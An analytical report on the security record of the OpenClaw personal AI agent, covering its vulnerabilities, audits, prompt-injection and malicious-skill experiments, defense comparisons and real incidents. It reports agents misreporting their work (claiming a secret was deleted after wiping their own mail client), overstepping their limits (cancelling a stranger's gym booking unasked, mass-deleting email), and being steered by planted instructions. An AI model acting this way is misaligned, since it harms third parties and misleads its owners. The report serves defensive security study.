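Some of the earliest systematic work came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding flaws in code. The day after OpenAI confirmed that it had hired Steinberger, Fort reported in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that AISLE had found 15 of the 73 vulnerabilities published by then. One was critical, nine were high and five were moderate. The critical flaw, scored 9.4, was in a voice-call add-on whose check on incoming callers could accept someone with no caller ID.

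Most of the 15 were failures to check correctly whether the person contacting the agent had permission to do so. AISLE was advertising its product, but OpenClaw's public credits support AISLE's count, and the pattern matches what the university researchers found later. Fort also mentions that in January the project had stopped accepting strangers' messages by default and begun to require pairing. OpenClaw had therefore changed one of its worst defaults before OpenAI hired its creator.

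CVE-2026-25253 is among the best documented of OpenClaw's early flaws. The control page, which users open in a browser, accepted a gateway address from a web link, connected to it automatically, and sent it the user's login token, which works like a password. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, an attacker with the token could turn off safety controls and run commands. Even an installation that accepted connections only from its own machine was vulnerable, because the user's browser ran on that machine.

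INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue, gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8. The American cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). CISA said that a working demonstration existed and that a successful attack would give total control, but that attackers could not easily automate it. Researchers at DepthFirst found the flaw, and OpenClaw released a fix in version 2026.1.29 shortly before the details became public.

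Suwansathit and colleagues describe two other places in the code with the same mistake, where OpenClaw accepted a gateway address from outside and could send a token to it. In one of them, the maintainers fixed the flaw by making the program ignore the supplied address and use the one in the user's settings. This case shows why a developer who fixes a flaw should look for the same problem elsewhere.

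In April the security company Cyera reported four more flaws. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them and their repairs:

| Type of flaw | Cyera's score | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox checked where a file was before writing to it, but the location could change in between | 9.6 | Keep hold of the checked file and verify its true location |
| The rules on commands missed a way for an approved command to reveal stored passwords and keys | 8.8 | Examine commands more strictly |
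| A program on the same machine could declare itself the owner, and OpenClaw believed it | 7.8 | Have the server issue proof of ownership |
| The sandbox had the same gap between checking and acting when it read files | 7.7 | Same as for writing |

An attacker would first need some influence over the agent, for example through prompt injection or a malicious plug-in. The attacker could then use the flaws to turn a limited break-in into lasting control of the machine. Three of the four flaws affected only users who had taken extra precautions. Two affected only those who had turned on the sandbox, and the other affected only those who had restricted commands to an approved list. Users who left the sandbox off, which is the default, had no barrier around the agent's access to files.

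Cyera reported the flaws on April 22, and OpenClaw published fixes the next day. Cyera publicized its findings in May. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) lists two scores for each sandbox flaw, 9.6 and 6.3 for the write flaw and 7.7 and 6.3 for the read flaw. The write flaw is therefore critical on one score and medium on the other, so any count of critical flaws can change depending on which score is used.

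### The September audit

OpenClaw announced in September that the security company Trail of Bits had completed a broad audit. OpenAI arranged it through Patch the Planet, a programme that helps open-source projects find and repair flaws. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account, Trail of Bits used AI to search the code, and its experts reviewed the findings. They confirmed 24 flaws, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical.

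Some of the flaws occurred because permissions were lost as a request passed through several steps, so a limit the user had set on an agent might not be applied later in the same job. Others arose because OpenClaw used more than one internal name for the same thing, or because it checked one resource and then acted on another. Trail of Bits also found that an agent in the middle of a long task could keep using access that the user had since withdrawn. The remedy is to check permissions during the task as well as at the start.

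The project says it has fixed everything that required action, in version 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33, a long-term release for people who prefer fewer changes.

These results look better than February's. AISLE rated 10 of the 15 flaws it reported high or critical, while only 2 of the 24 in the audit were rated high. Part of the difference may come from who rated the flaws and where they looked, but it is consistent with the project's claim that months of repairs had removed many of the worst problems. OpenAI, the audit's sponsor, had an interest in the outcome because of its ties to the project, but an outside firm did the work, and 24 confirmed flaws is an unflattering result.

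The causes of these flaws are less encouraging than the ratings, because the project has repaired individual flaws quickly but has taken much longer to get rid of the habits that produce them. CertiK warned in March about gaps between what OpenClaw checked and what it did, Cyera found two such gaps in April, and Trail of Bits found more in the summer. A flaw announced in July also resembles the problem of withdrawn access. According to GitLab's *GHSA-275c-xpvc-jgfw* (2026), OpenClaw could keep accepting old passwords from the chat services Slack and Zalo after the user had replaced them.

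### Flaws in the AI companies' own software

OpenClaw's record is easier to judge alongside those of similar products. The closest comparison is large companies' coding agents, which also read outside material and run commands on a user's computer, and which also have serious flaws. In July, AISLE announced a flaw that affected Google's Antigravity and the code editors Cursor and VS Code. It could let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click.

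The number of published flaws is a poor basis for ranking the products. Flaws in software that people install usually get a public advisory because each user has to know to update. A company may not need to announce a fix to a service it hosts, so OpenAI's Dots could have as many flaws as OpenClaw but far fewer published ones.

A break-in at OpenAI in July illustrates the difference. Three researchers from Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's private code in less than 72 hours with help from Anthropic's Claude, according to *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026). *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) explains that they relied on two flaws. The first, which now has a CVE number and a score of 8.8, was in how Discourse, the open-source software behind OpenAI's public forum, handled images. The second was in OpenAI's own sign-in system. Someone counting CVEs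 would find the first flaw under Discourse, although the second let the researchers get from the forum to OpenAI's code.

Trent adds that a fix for the image flaw already existed, but nobody had treated it as a security fix, so the version the forum used had never received it. Publishing an advisory makes a project's record look worse, but it also alerts users that they need to update. A developer who fixes flaws silently will have fewer advisories and may leave users in more danger.

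### Why counts are a poor guide

The number of published flaws in OpenClaw has depended heavily on how many people were looking for them. Suwansathit and colleagues divide their 470 advisories into three waves: 73 in the 17 days to February 16, 150 in the last 12 days of February, and 247 from March 1 to April 15. The rate rose from about four a day to more than 12, then fell to about five. It rose because news of the project had attracted researchers, so these changes do not mean that OpenClaw became three times as dangerous and then recovered.

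They describe the first wave as a coordinated audit, but Fort's list of credits suggests it was less organized. AISLE examined OpenClaw for a couple of weeks and received 15 of the 73 credits, raising the total by about a quarter. The next five reporters had 29 between them, and the rest were spread among other people.

Experience with other software supports the same conclusion. Trail of Bits quotes the maintainer of a project that had paid for an audit the year before and had since received countless reports from people using AI. The Patch the Planet team still found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. AISLE says it found six in curl after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. If a good team can miss six flaws in mature code, a product with no published flaws may still have some that another team would find.

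The number of flaws also depends on the size of the software. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports more than 80,000 recorded changes to the project by late August, and more changes mean more chances for mistakes. A small agent with a tenth as many flaws could easily be less secure.

Even people who agree on what they are counting can get different totals. CertiK found more than 280 advisories by mid-March but only a little over 100 CVEs. The security company Corgea's public list includes entries marked as duplicates. Cybersecurity Help published 31 OpenClaw flaws in a single bulletin, *SB2026050124* (2026), and at least one affected only people who had changed a particular setting. A flaw that revealed the software's version and the names of its agents, which GCVE (2026) scores at 5.3, adds as much to the total as one that lets an anonymous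 caller command the agent.

### Better measures

OpenClaw did well on repair speed in the Cyera case, going from report to fix in one day, and it fixed CVE-2026-25253 before the details were public. But these are prominent examples, and a company under public scrutiny has good reason to hurry. The median repair time for all 535 published advisories, along with the time for the slowest tenth, would be a fairer test.

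OpenClaw's fast releases have sometimes made it harder for users to stay up to date. Steinberger admits that the project "shipped fast even when fast hurt", and its blog describes a rough week of trouble around two releases in late April, just after the Cyera fixes. Users may put off the next update if an earlier one broke their agent. The long-term releases OpenClaw introduced later should help if they get security fixes as promptly as the main version.

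A quick repair can also be incomplete. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* concerns a safeguard that was supposed to stop the model from changing the agent's protected settings but missed several, including those for the sandbox and for logins. The maintainers added the missing settings to the forbidden list in version 2026.4.20, but they soon faced the same problem again. In version 2026.4.23 they instead allowed the model to change only a few harmless settings. The second repair is much stronger because it also protects any setting the developers forget to consider.

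Incomplete repairs may become a bigger concern as developers use AI to write them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complicated flaws. Few attempts blocked every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but did not fix the underlying cause. Trail of Bits responded that the experiment "misrepresents AI patching" and published data from its own projects. The two sides disagree about how often AI repairs fail, but a buyer can reasonably ask any developer to say who checks its AI-written repairs.

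Repeated causes are probably the most useful measure, because they show whether a developer is learning from past flaws. In OpenClaw, two such causes are connections that identify people by changeable names and parts of the program that each make their own security checks. Removing them would make a large group of future flaws much less likely. OpenClaw reports that it receives far fewer advisories than it did at the start of the year, which could be due to such improvements or to researchers losing interest.

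Developers can also reduce the amount of code that an attacker can reach. In October Anthropic used Claude to look for ways to do this in 25 open-source projects and identified 493 issues. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who calls reducing the attack surface "the one thing that reliably works". OpenClaw has moved many functions out of its core and into optional plug-ins, so now only people who install them carry the risk from that code. Under SECURITY.md, those people are trusting the plug-ins as fully as anything else on their computer.

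## What controlled attacks on personal agents have found

OpenClaw's published advisories leave out most prompt injections, so researchers have to measure that risk by running their own attacks on agents. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. The rate depends heavily on the model, the agent's permissions and how hard the attackers tried, so it means little without those details.

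### Malicious skills

*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenClaw would follow harmful instructions hidden in skills. The researchers found 74 skills in ClawHub's archive that security scanners had flagged, and chose 10 whose harmful effects they could observe. Eight tried to make the agent install malicious software. The researchers first ran the skills unchanged, then used their tool to rewrite each one repeatedly based on what the agent had done, with up to 20 runs per skill.

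| Model behind OpenClaw | Original skills that worked | Rewritten skills that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The rewritten skills did not rely on a flaw in OpenClaw's code. They made the harmful step look like a normal part of the job, or told the agent that no person needed to be involved. In one test, OpenClaw noted that the skill was probably an attack but kept running commands and eventually ran the attacker's. Getting a model to recognize attacks is therefore not enough unless something also stops the agent when the model recognizes one.

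Ten skills are too few to rank the three models. The researchers also counted a rewritten skill as successful if any of its runs worked, so the 90% figure can overstate the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If each run had a fixed 11% chance of success, 20 runs would produce at least one success about 90% of the time. The test still reflects how a patient criminal could work, because OpenClaw is free and an attacker can test skills on a private copy, then publish only the version that works.

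### Instructions that stay in the agent's files

OpenClaw keeps files containing its standing instructions, its memory, a profile of the user and a description of its persona, and it loads them again in later sessions. A planted email may affect only the task at hand, but an attacker who uses it to get an instruction into one of these files can influence the agent long after the email is gone.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the two halves of such an attack separately. In one half, the agent came across malicious material during an ordinary task, and the researchers checked whether it saved the planted instruction or installed the planted skill. In the other, the instruction was already in place, and they checked whether the agent carried it out during a later task. The attackers could not message the agent directly and could only plant material in the webpages, emails,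 files and skills that it used.

The researchers used 150 cases for each half and ran OpenClaw on its default settings with four models, or 600 runs per half.

| Model behind OpenClaw | Saved the planted instruction | Carried out a saved instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.7% | 44.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.3% | 90.7% |
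| Average | 65.7% | 69.2% |

No model was best at both refusing to save planted instructions and refusing to obey them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least likely to save one but the second most likely to obey one. OpenClaw was easiest to trick into changing its persona file, but it was most likely to obey instructions in its standing instructions file. A developer could reduce both risks by requiring the user's approval for any change to these files.

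These rates overstate the danger of a typical attack. An AI model wrote the cases, and the researchers kept only those that had already worked in a trial run against OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. After 1,500 attempts at writing cases, about 20% of those for the first half and 46% of those for the second had qualified. Some rejects were faulty tests rather than failed attacks, so the success rate of a new attack on that combination is probably somewhat higher than these figures. But each successful case cost less than 10 cents to produce, so an attacker could afford many failures.

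The DeepSeek results also show how unpredictable agents are. Every case had already worked once with that model, yet nearly a fifth of the first group failed when the researchers reran them.

### How much defenses helped

Li and colleagues ran the same cases against three agents designed with more attention to security, including Nvidia's NemoClaw, which packages OpenClaw inside a secure environment.

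| Agent | Saved the planted instruction | Carried out a saved instruction | Completed the user's task (first half / second half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 69.2% | 78.5% / 72.9% |
| NemoClaw | 56.2% | 50.9% | 74.0% / 53.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 35.8% | 72.2% / 61.0% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 10.5% | 52.8% / 50.2% |

NemoClaw could not run with Gemini in this test, so its averages cover only three models. OpenClaw's averages with the same three were 69.3% in the first half of the test and 68.2% in the second, so NemoClaw's improvement was a little larger than the table suggests in the first half and a little smaller in the second. The benefit also varied greatly by model. NemoClaw cut the rate of saved instructions from 64.7% to 37.3% with GPT-5.4, but only from 62% to 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A secure environment limits which files and networks an agent can reach, but it probably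 does less to stop the agent from changing its own instructions, because the agent needs access to them.

SeClaw resisted most attacks but failed to complete about half of the users' tasks. Attack success rates have to appear alongside task completion rates, because an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

Zhang and colleagues compared individual defenses on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. They ran GPT-4.1, a much older model, on 31 user tasks, up to 100 times each.

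| Defense | Attacks that worked at least once | User tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 85.0% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool result | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Mark outside text as data | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| Stop when a detector finds an attack | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Allow only the tools the task needs | 17.4% | 81.7% |

OpenClaw also marks outside text as untrusted. In this test, this barely helped against an attacker who kept adapting, although marking may work better with newer models. The detector stopped most attacks but also interrupted so many harmless tasks that few people would leave it on.

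Repeating the user's request as a defense cut the success rate of a simpler automated attack from 41.2% to 17.4%, but it cut the success rate of the researchers' adaptive attack by less than five percentage points. A developer who tested only the simpler attack would have badly overestimated the protection.

Limiting the agent to the tools it needed worked best of the four defenses. It also reduced successful attacks on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, from nine out of 10 to five. It would help less with an email assistant, which needs to read and send messages, because a thief would want those same tools.

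The IBM penetration tests covered earlier also support placing limits outside the model. In their second test, Eykholt and colleagues attacked a commercial platform on which customers build their own agents. They asked an agent to write code that would give them remote control of the machine running it. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. Another feature let customers run their own code without involving the model, so safety training could not have blocked this route. The machine also kept files from earlier sessions, which could have exposed one customer's data to another. Penetration testers look for any way in and do not normally calculate a success rate, so these findings show that the break-ins were possible but not how often an attacker would succeed.

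Models have particular trouble with attacks that begin with requests that seem harmless. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) covers more than 1,200 rounds of attacks on OpenClaw and five related products. The agents often treated requests to list files or probe a network as ordinary troubleshooting. An attacker might make the same requests to find out what is worth stealing, and a model that judges each request separately can approve every step of the attack.

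### The dispute over *Agents of Chaos*

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that attracted the most attention. In February 2026, the team invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents. The experiment did not measure a success rate. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, and they had email accounts and access to Discord, where owners, other researchers and other agents could message them. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. The team upgraded OpenClaw on February 10, during the study.

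The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash, then pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own mail program and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and Ash's owner had to set up the program again.

Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly. But when a researcher asked for the contents of the emails instead, it handed over the message with the number still in it, along with bank details. After someone who was not its owner complained of a technical problem and said time was running out, the agent Ash gave that person a list of 124 emails and later the full text of nine.

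One researcher tried to take control of Ash by adopting its owner's display name on Discord. The attempt failed in the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, because Ash detected that the account's permanent ID number did not match the owner's. It worked in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. The researcher then got Ash to delete its memory files and give administrative access to someone else. OpenClaw's code had repeatedly contained a similar flaw, identifying people by names they could change, but here the error was in the model's response.

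In a slower attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for the Discord server and save a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules and later added harmful ones. Ash refused to follow them about half the time. After each refusal, the researcher reworded the rule, and Ash eventually complied in every case.

The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused more than 14 variations of a request that used fake system settings and similar tricks to claim authority. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email even after a researcher insisted it was a harmless exercise, and another agent refused to alter stored messages.

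The paper describes eleven main cases and five in which the attack did not go as planned. These counts cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because the team did not record every unsuccessful attempt and one of the eleven main cases is about two agents helping each other download a research paper. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that serious failures could happen, not estimate how often they do.

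On OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger objected that the researchers had used "sudo mode with disabled guardrails, broad shell access and no sandboxing" and presented the results as if ordinary users would get the same setup. ("Sudo" gives a program administrator rights.) In his view, the experiment mainly showed what happens when people share an agent with others they do not trust, which OpenClaw already warns against under its one-trusted-person model.

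The February version of the paper had disclosed most of this. It said the agents had unrestricted command access, administrator rights in some cases, and no limits on their tools. But it did not clearly say that these choices differed from OpenClaw's defaults, or that the project advised against letting untrusted people message an agent. A later version says both, and describes the setup as "a homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system".

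Steinberger noted the added acknowledgement but complained that the headlines had not changed. For example, the full headline of The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* accurately says that the agent destroyed its own mail program and called the problem fixed, but does not mention the unusual permissions or that the request came from someone other than the owner.

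Steinberger is right about the most important difference, which is that most of OpenClaw's chat channels do not process messages from strangers by default. Many of the attacks depended on strangers being able to talk to the agents. The paper's abstract still refers to "realistic deployment settings", which is hard to reconcile with the later acknowledgement.

But the setup was closer to the defaults than he suggests. Eykholt and colleagues found that OpenClaw's main session also ran outside the sandbox by default that month, and the agent can normally run commands without asking. The experiment was safer than an ordinary laptop installation in one respect, because the researchers used virtual machines that kept the agents away from anyone's personal files.

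Some of the failures also had little to do with administrator rights. An agent can reveal a private email with only mailbox access, and it can report a deletion that did not happen without any special permission. Restricting chat also does not keep strangers away from an agent that reads email. In one case, a researcher used email to get two agents to keep a growing record of their conversations, then sent more than ten large attachments, and the mail server stopped working. The study is therefore good evidence of what can go wrong when outsiders can reach an agent, but weak evidence of how often a careful user with a private agent would have these problems.

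### Why published rates cannot be ranked

AI companies publish some of their own prompt injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. The lowest figure among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would identify the safest company only if all four had run the same test under the same conditions.

Li and colleagues show how much the choice of test matters by comparing their cases with three earlier sets:

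| Test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1% or less | 1% or less |
| AgentDyn | 1% or less | 1% or less |
| DTap | 40.0% | 25.2% |
| AutoRedClaw, saving a planted instruction | 64.7% | 62.0% |

A company could truthfully report that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeed 1% or 65% of the time, depending on the test it cites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks considerably safer than GPT-5.4 on DTap but only slightly safer on the newest test. Results differ partly because Li and colleagues selected attacks that had already worked, while developers have had since 2024 to prepare for AgentDojo.

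The number of attempts matters just as much. For the same model, the attack success rate for single attempts will be much lower than a rate that counts an attack as successful if any of 20 attempts works. Tests also differ in whether they use a fixed list of attacks or let the attacker learn from each failure.

Companies can also use the same name for different tests. One may test a model alone, while another tests a finished product with filters, limits on tools and requests for the user's approval. The second company will probably report a lower rate even if its model is no better. That figure may be more useful to its customers, but it won't apply to someone who uses the same model in OpenClaw without those safeguards.

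The tests define a successful attack differently and run in different settings. The contest that produced the 0.5% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 counted only attacks that the agent hid from the user, so a test that counted every harmful action would give a higher rate. Li and colleagues used imitation websites, while *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) used a live OpenClaw installation with the researchers' own accounts and the payment service Stripe in test mode.

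Comparisons within one test are much more reliable than comparisons between tests, because the attacks and rules stay the same. A system card is most useful when it includes the attack success rate after one attempt and after many, with safeguards on and off, and whether the attackers could adapt. Readers can then at least find the figure that best matches how they plan to use the model.

### What a low rate means over many attempts

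If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attacks all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Sending 300 emails costs almost nothing, so a rate that sounds low can still leave a person with little protection from a determined attacker.

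Real attempts are not independent, and the true figure could be higher or lower. An attacker who sends the same message 100 times may get nearly the same response each time. In the extreme case, a 1% average could mean that one agent in a hundred always obeys the message and the rest never do, so sending 100 copies to one person would still have only a 1% chance of success. A user or mail provider might also notice the first few attempts and block later ones.

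On the other hand, attackers can improve their methods. The researcher who kept rewording Ash's rules eventually got an agent that had refused half the time to comply every time, and Zhang and colleagues' rewritten skills were far more effective than the originals. One successful attack can also make the next more likely to succeed, since an instruction saved in the agent's memory may weaken its resistance.

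Whether the results of separate attacks are independent matters much less to a criminal who does not care which person is the victim. Someone who sends one message to each of a million agents, with an average success rate of 1%, can expect about 10,000 successes even if the results are not independent.

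## What has been observed in agents people actually run

The attack tests used agents that researchers had set up themselves. Evidence about agents in everyday use comes from scans of the internet, malware that researchers found on ClawHub, and a few public accounts of agents that took unwanted actions.

### Installations open to the internet

A scanning program finds exposed software by trying to connect to a huge number of internet addresses and checking whether any reply looks typical of the product. OpenClaw's gateway is easy to scan for because it uses the same port, or numbered entry point, unless the owner changes it, according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*. Scans miss ordinary installations, which accept only local connections, and mostly find those whose owners changed that setting or run OpenClaw in a container.

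Published counts of exposed installations vary widely. The most detailed came in early 2026 from SecurityScorecard, a company that rates other firms' security. According to hackernoobtips, a secondary source, the company found 40,214 exposed installations at 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries. It judged 63% of the installations vulnerable and said attackers could run their own code on 12,812 of them, or about 32%.

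CertiK reports more than 135,000 installations in 82 countries. Datawhale, which publishes an OpenClaw tutorial, attributes that number to a joint scan in February by Bitdefender, Admin By Request and The Register. The Register is a news site and probably reported the scan rather than running it, so it is unclear who counted the installations and how.

The largest figure, 245,000 servers, appeared in a May headline on OpenClaw News, a site written by an AI assistant. The headline linked the figure to the four flaws that Cyera had reported. Even if the count is right, a stranger could not necessarily have used those flaws to take over all of those servers, because an attacker first needed some influence over the agent.

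These counts are a poor guide to growth. One scan may count only the installations that respond on a single day, while another may total all those seen over several weeks. A rented server can change its address and be counted twice, and several installations can share one address, as many did in SecurityScorecard's results. The sixfold difference between the smallest and largest counts could come partly from how each scan counted.

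An installation is reachable if it responds to connections from strangers, even if only with a login page. It is exploitable if it has no password or runs a version with a flaw that lets outsiders bypass the login, and compromised only once somebody has got in. A scan can establish that an installation is reachable, and can often use its version number to estimate whether it is exploitable. Confirming that estimate would usually mean breaking into someone else's computer. Proof of a compromise normally has to come from the machine's own records, which the owner holds and may never check.

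The best evidence of actual leaks involves far fewer installations. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an investigation by Krebs on Security (2026) that found hundreds of exposed control pages. These pages revealed complete settings files, including passwords and keys for other services. Anyone who found such a page could have used those keys, but it is not known how many people did.

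Sources also disagree about why so many installations were exposed. hackernoobtips blames OpenClaw for accepting connections from any network by default, but an advisory in GitLab's database, covering versions up to 2026.2.9, describes the gateway as local-only by default. Much of the exposure probably came from container settings and from owners who wanted to reach their agent from elsewhere. OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, is meant to prevent the worst cases. Its guided setup blocks a network installation that would be accessible without a login, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*.

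### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Users can also compromise their own agents by installing malicious skills. Security researchers found 341 of these on the ClawHub marketplace in early 2026, and the count passed 800 in February, roughly 20% of the marketplace. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* describes the campaign, which researchers named ClawHavoc. Its main target was a file where OpenClaw stored the user's keys for other services in plain text. Every skill could read this file, so a skill that claimed to do something minor could steal all the keys in it.

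The 20% figure is out of date. It implies that ClawHub had only about 4,000 skills at the time, whereas a later analysis cited by Zheng and colleagues covered 67,453 submissions. Eight hundred would be little more than 1% of those. The current share could be higher or lower, because criminals kept uploading skills and the marketplace kept removing them. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another group of malicious skills, which included two infostealers for Apple computers. Infostealers search a machine for saved passwords and similar data and send them to a criminal.

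The later analysis also compared three automated scanners and found that they rarely flagged the same skills. Of the skills flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one scanner and just 0.69% by all three. This is partly because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal mainly checks for known malware packaged with a skill, while SkillSpector is meant to detect dangerous instructions. A skill may contain no malware itself but include text that gets the agent to download some.

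If ClawHub blocked only the skills that all three scanners flagged, it would let through more than 99% of the suspicious ones. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would catch more malware, but it would also block skills from many honest authors and still miss some attacks. Zheng and colleagues cite a test, SkillVetBench, in which simpler scanning methods missed up to 89% of malicious skills.

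Malware scanning already causes problems for some honest authors. Of the more than 700 moderation issues that OpenClaw closed in one month, about 460 were appeals over wrongly flagged skills, or about 15 a day. Each appeal takes time the team could spend looking for real malware. The scanner's overall error rate may be higher or lower than this suggests, since the figures leave out correct flags that nobody appealed and honest authors who gave up.

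Screening has improved since the winter. OpenClaw rebuilt ClawHub's security with help from the software company Convex. Version 2.0 also shows where a plug-in came from before the user installs it, according to TechSpot. That helps against impostors, but less against a criminal who publishes under a new name or steals an established author's account.

Some malware reached OpenClaw users without passing through ClawHub, so ClawHub's scanners could not have stopped it. In early 2026, an attacker stole a maintainer's login for Axios, a widely used code library, and published a version that installed a remote-control program on Windows, Linux and Apple machines. Zheng and colleagues report that the attack affected computers running OpenClaw, and that the security product OneSEC found signs that the malicious code had run on some machines. These signs are stronger evidence of harm than a count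 of malicious skills, which does not show how many people installed them or lost anything.

### Harm without an attacker

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described how OpenClaw had started deleting her email even though she had told it to check with her before acting. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox. When it began deleting messages from her real inbox, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

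Yue said the real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the conversation to fit what the model could read, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Nobody had attacked the agent, and it had permission to delete email. Datawhale lists this kind of instruction loss as a separate risk from prompt injection, malicious add-ons and excessive privileges.

The case shows the weakness of putting a safety rule only in the conversation. If the email tool itself had required Yue to press a button before it deleted anything, shortening the conversation would have made no difference. A tool that moved messages to a recoverable folder would also have limited the damage. The sandbox would probably not have helped, because the messages were in an online account that the agent was supposed to use.

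In August, an Australian man's OpenClaw agent harmed someone else after he asked it to book him into a morning gym class. According to TechSpot, the agent found that the booking system would accept reservations months further ahead than the gym allowed, and then, without being asked, looked for a way to move him up the waiting list.

Willison (2026) quotes a message in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 told its owner that a gym's system did not check whether people were cancelling their own reservations. The agent said it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", that the cancellation had worked, and that its owner had moved from fourth to third.

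The security flaw was in the gym's software, so it would not appear in OpenClaw's record. But a responsible researcher would have tested the flaw on their own reservation or asked the gym first. The person who lost a place had never agreed to deal with an AI agent and had no settings to change. The agent software might have prevented this if it had required approval before changing anything that belonged to another person, and if it could recognize such a change.

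Another apparent OpenClaw agent submitted a small code change to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, the agent's account responded with a link to a blog post attacking him for prejudice. Willison (2026) concluded from the account that the agent seemed to be running on OpenClaw and acting on its own. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much its owner had encouraged it, so this case is weaker evidence than the other two.

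These incidents became public because they were surprising and somebody wrote about them. An agent that deletes one useful email is much less likely to make the news, and its owner may not notice. The known cases are therefore useful for deciding which safeguards to build, but not for estimating how often agents misbehave.

### The defaults in OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw 2.0, also numbered 2026.8.1, was the project's largest update, with more than 16,000 sets of code changes. It added many safeguards but left some of the most important ones for users to turn on.

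| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | Same machine only, except in containers | Keeps most outsiders away |
| Login to the gateway | Required | Protects installations that outsiders can reach |
| Messages from strangers | A pairing code in most chat apps | Stops most strangers from giving orders |
| Sandbox | Off | Lets commands run directly on the user's machine |
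| Encryption of the new secret store | None | Leaves keys readable to anyone who can open the files |

The first three defaults are cautious and control who can reach the agent. The last two affect how much damage follows when the agent obeys a planted email or the user installs a bad skill. OpenClaw tells people who keep its default settings that they are "in good shape". That is fair with regard to unauthorized people reaching the agent, but too reassuring about what the agent may do after reading something malicious.

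OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing* confirms that the sandbox is still off in the new version. Turning it on normally requires Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers. People who installed OpenClaw the usual way also have to build the container image themselves, and sandboxed commands fail until they do. The sandbox has no internet access unless the user allows it, and the agent sees a separate folder instead of the user's files.

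That would have made the ClawHavoc thefts much harder. OpenClaw warns that the sandbox is not a perfect barrier, since the gateway stays outside it and users can exempt individual tools. A compromise setting sandboxes group chats and other sessions but not the owner's main conversation. It would be a safer default for people who let others talk to their agent, though it still needs Docker.

In the spring, OpenClaw by default ran commands without asking for approval. Version 2.0 offers four access levels for each session, from read-only to full. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, existing sessions with no level set keep their previous behavior, so the update alone does not restrict them.

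The handling of passwords and keys has improved more. Before version 2.0, users could keep keys out of the settings files, but had to set this up for each key. OpenClaw warned that the agent could still read any copies left in plain text. Version 2.0 has a shared secret store, and the agent can ask for a key through a masked prompt, so the user can enter it without the model seeing it.

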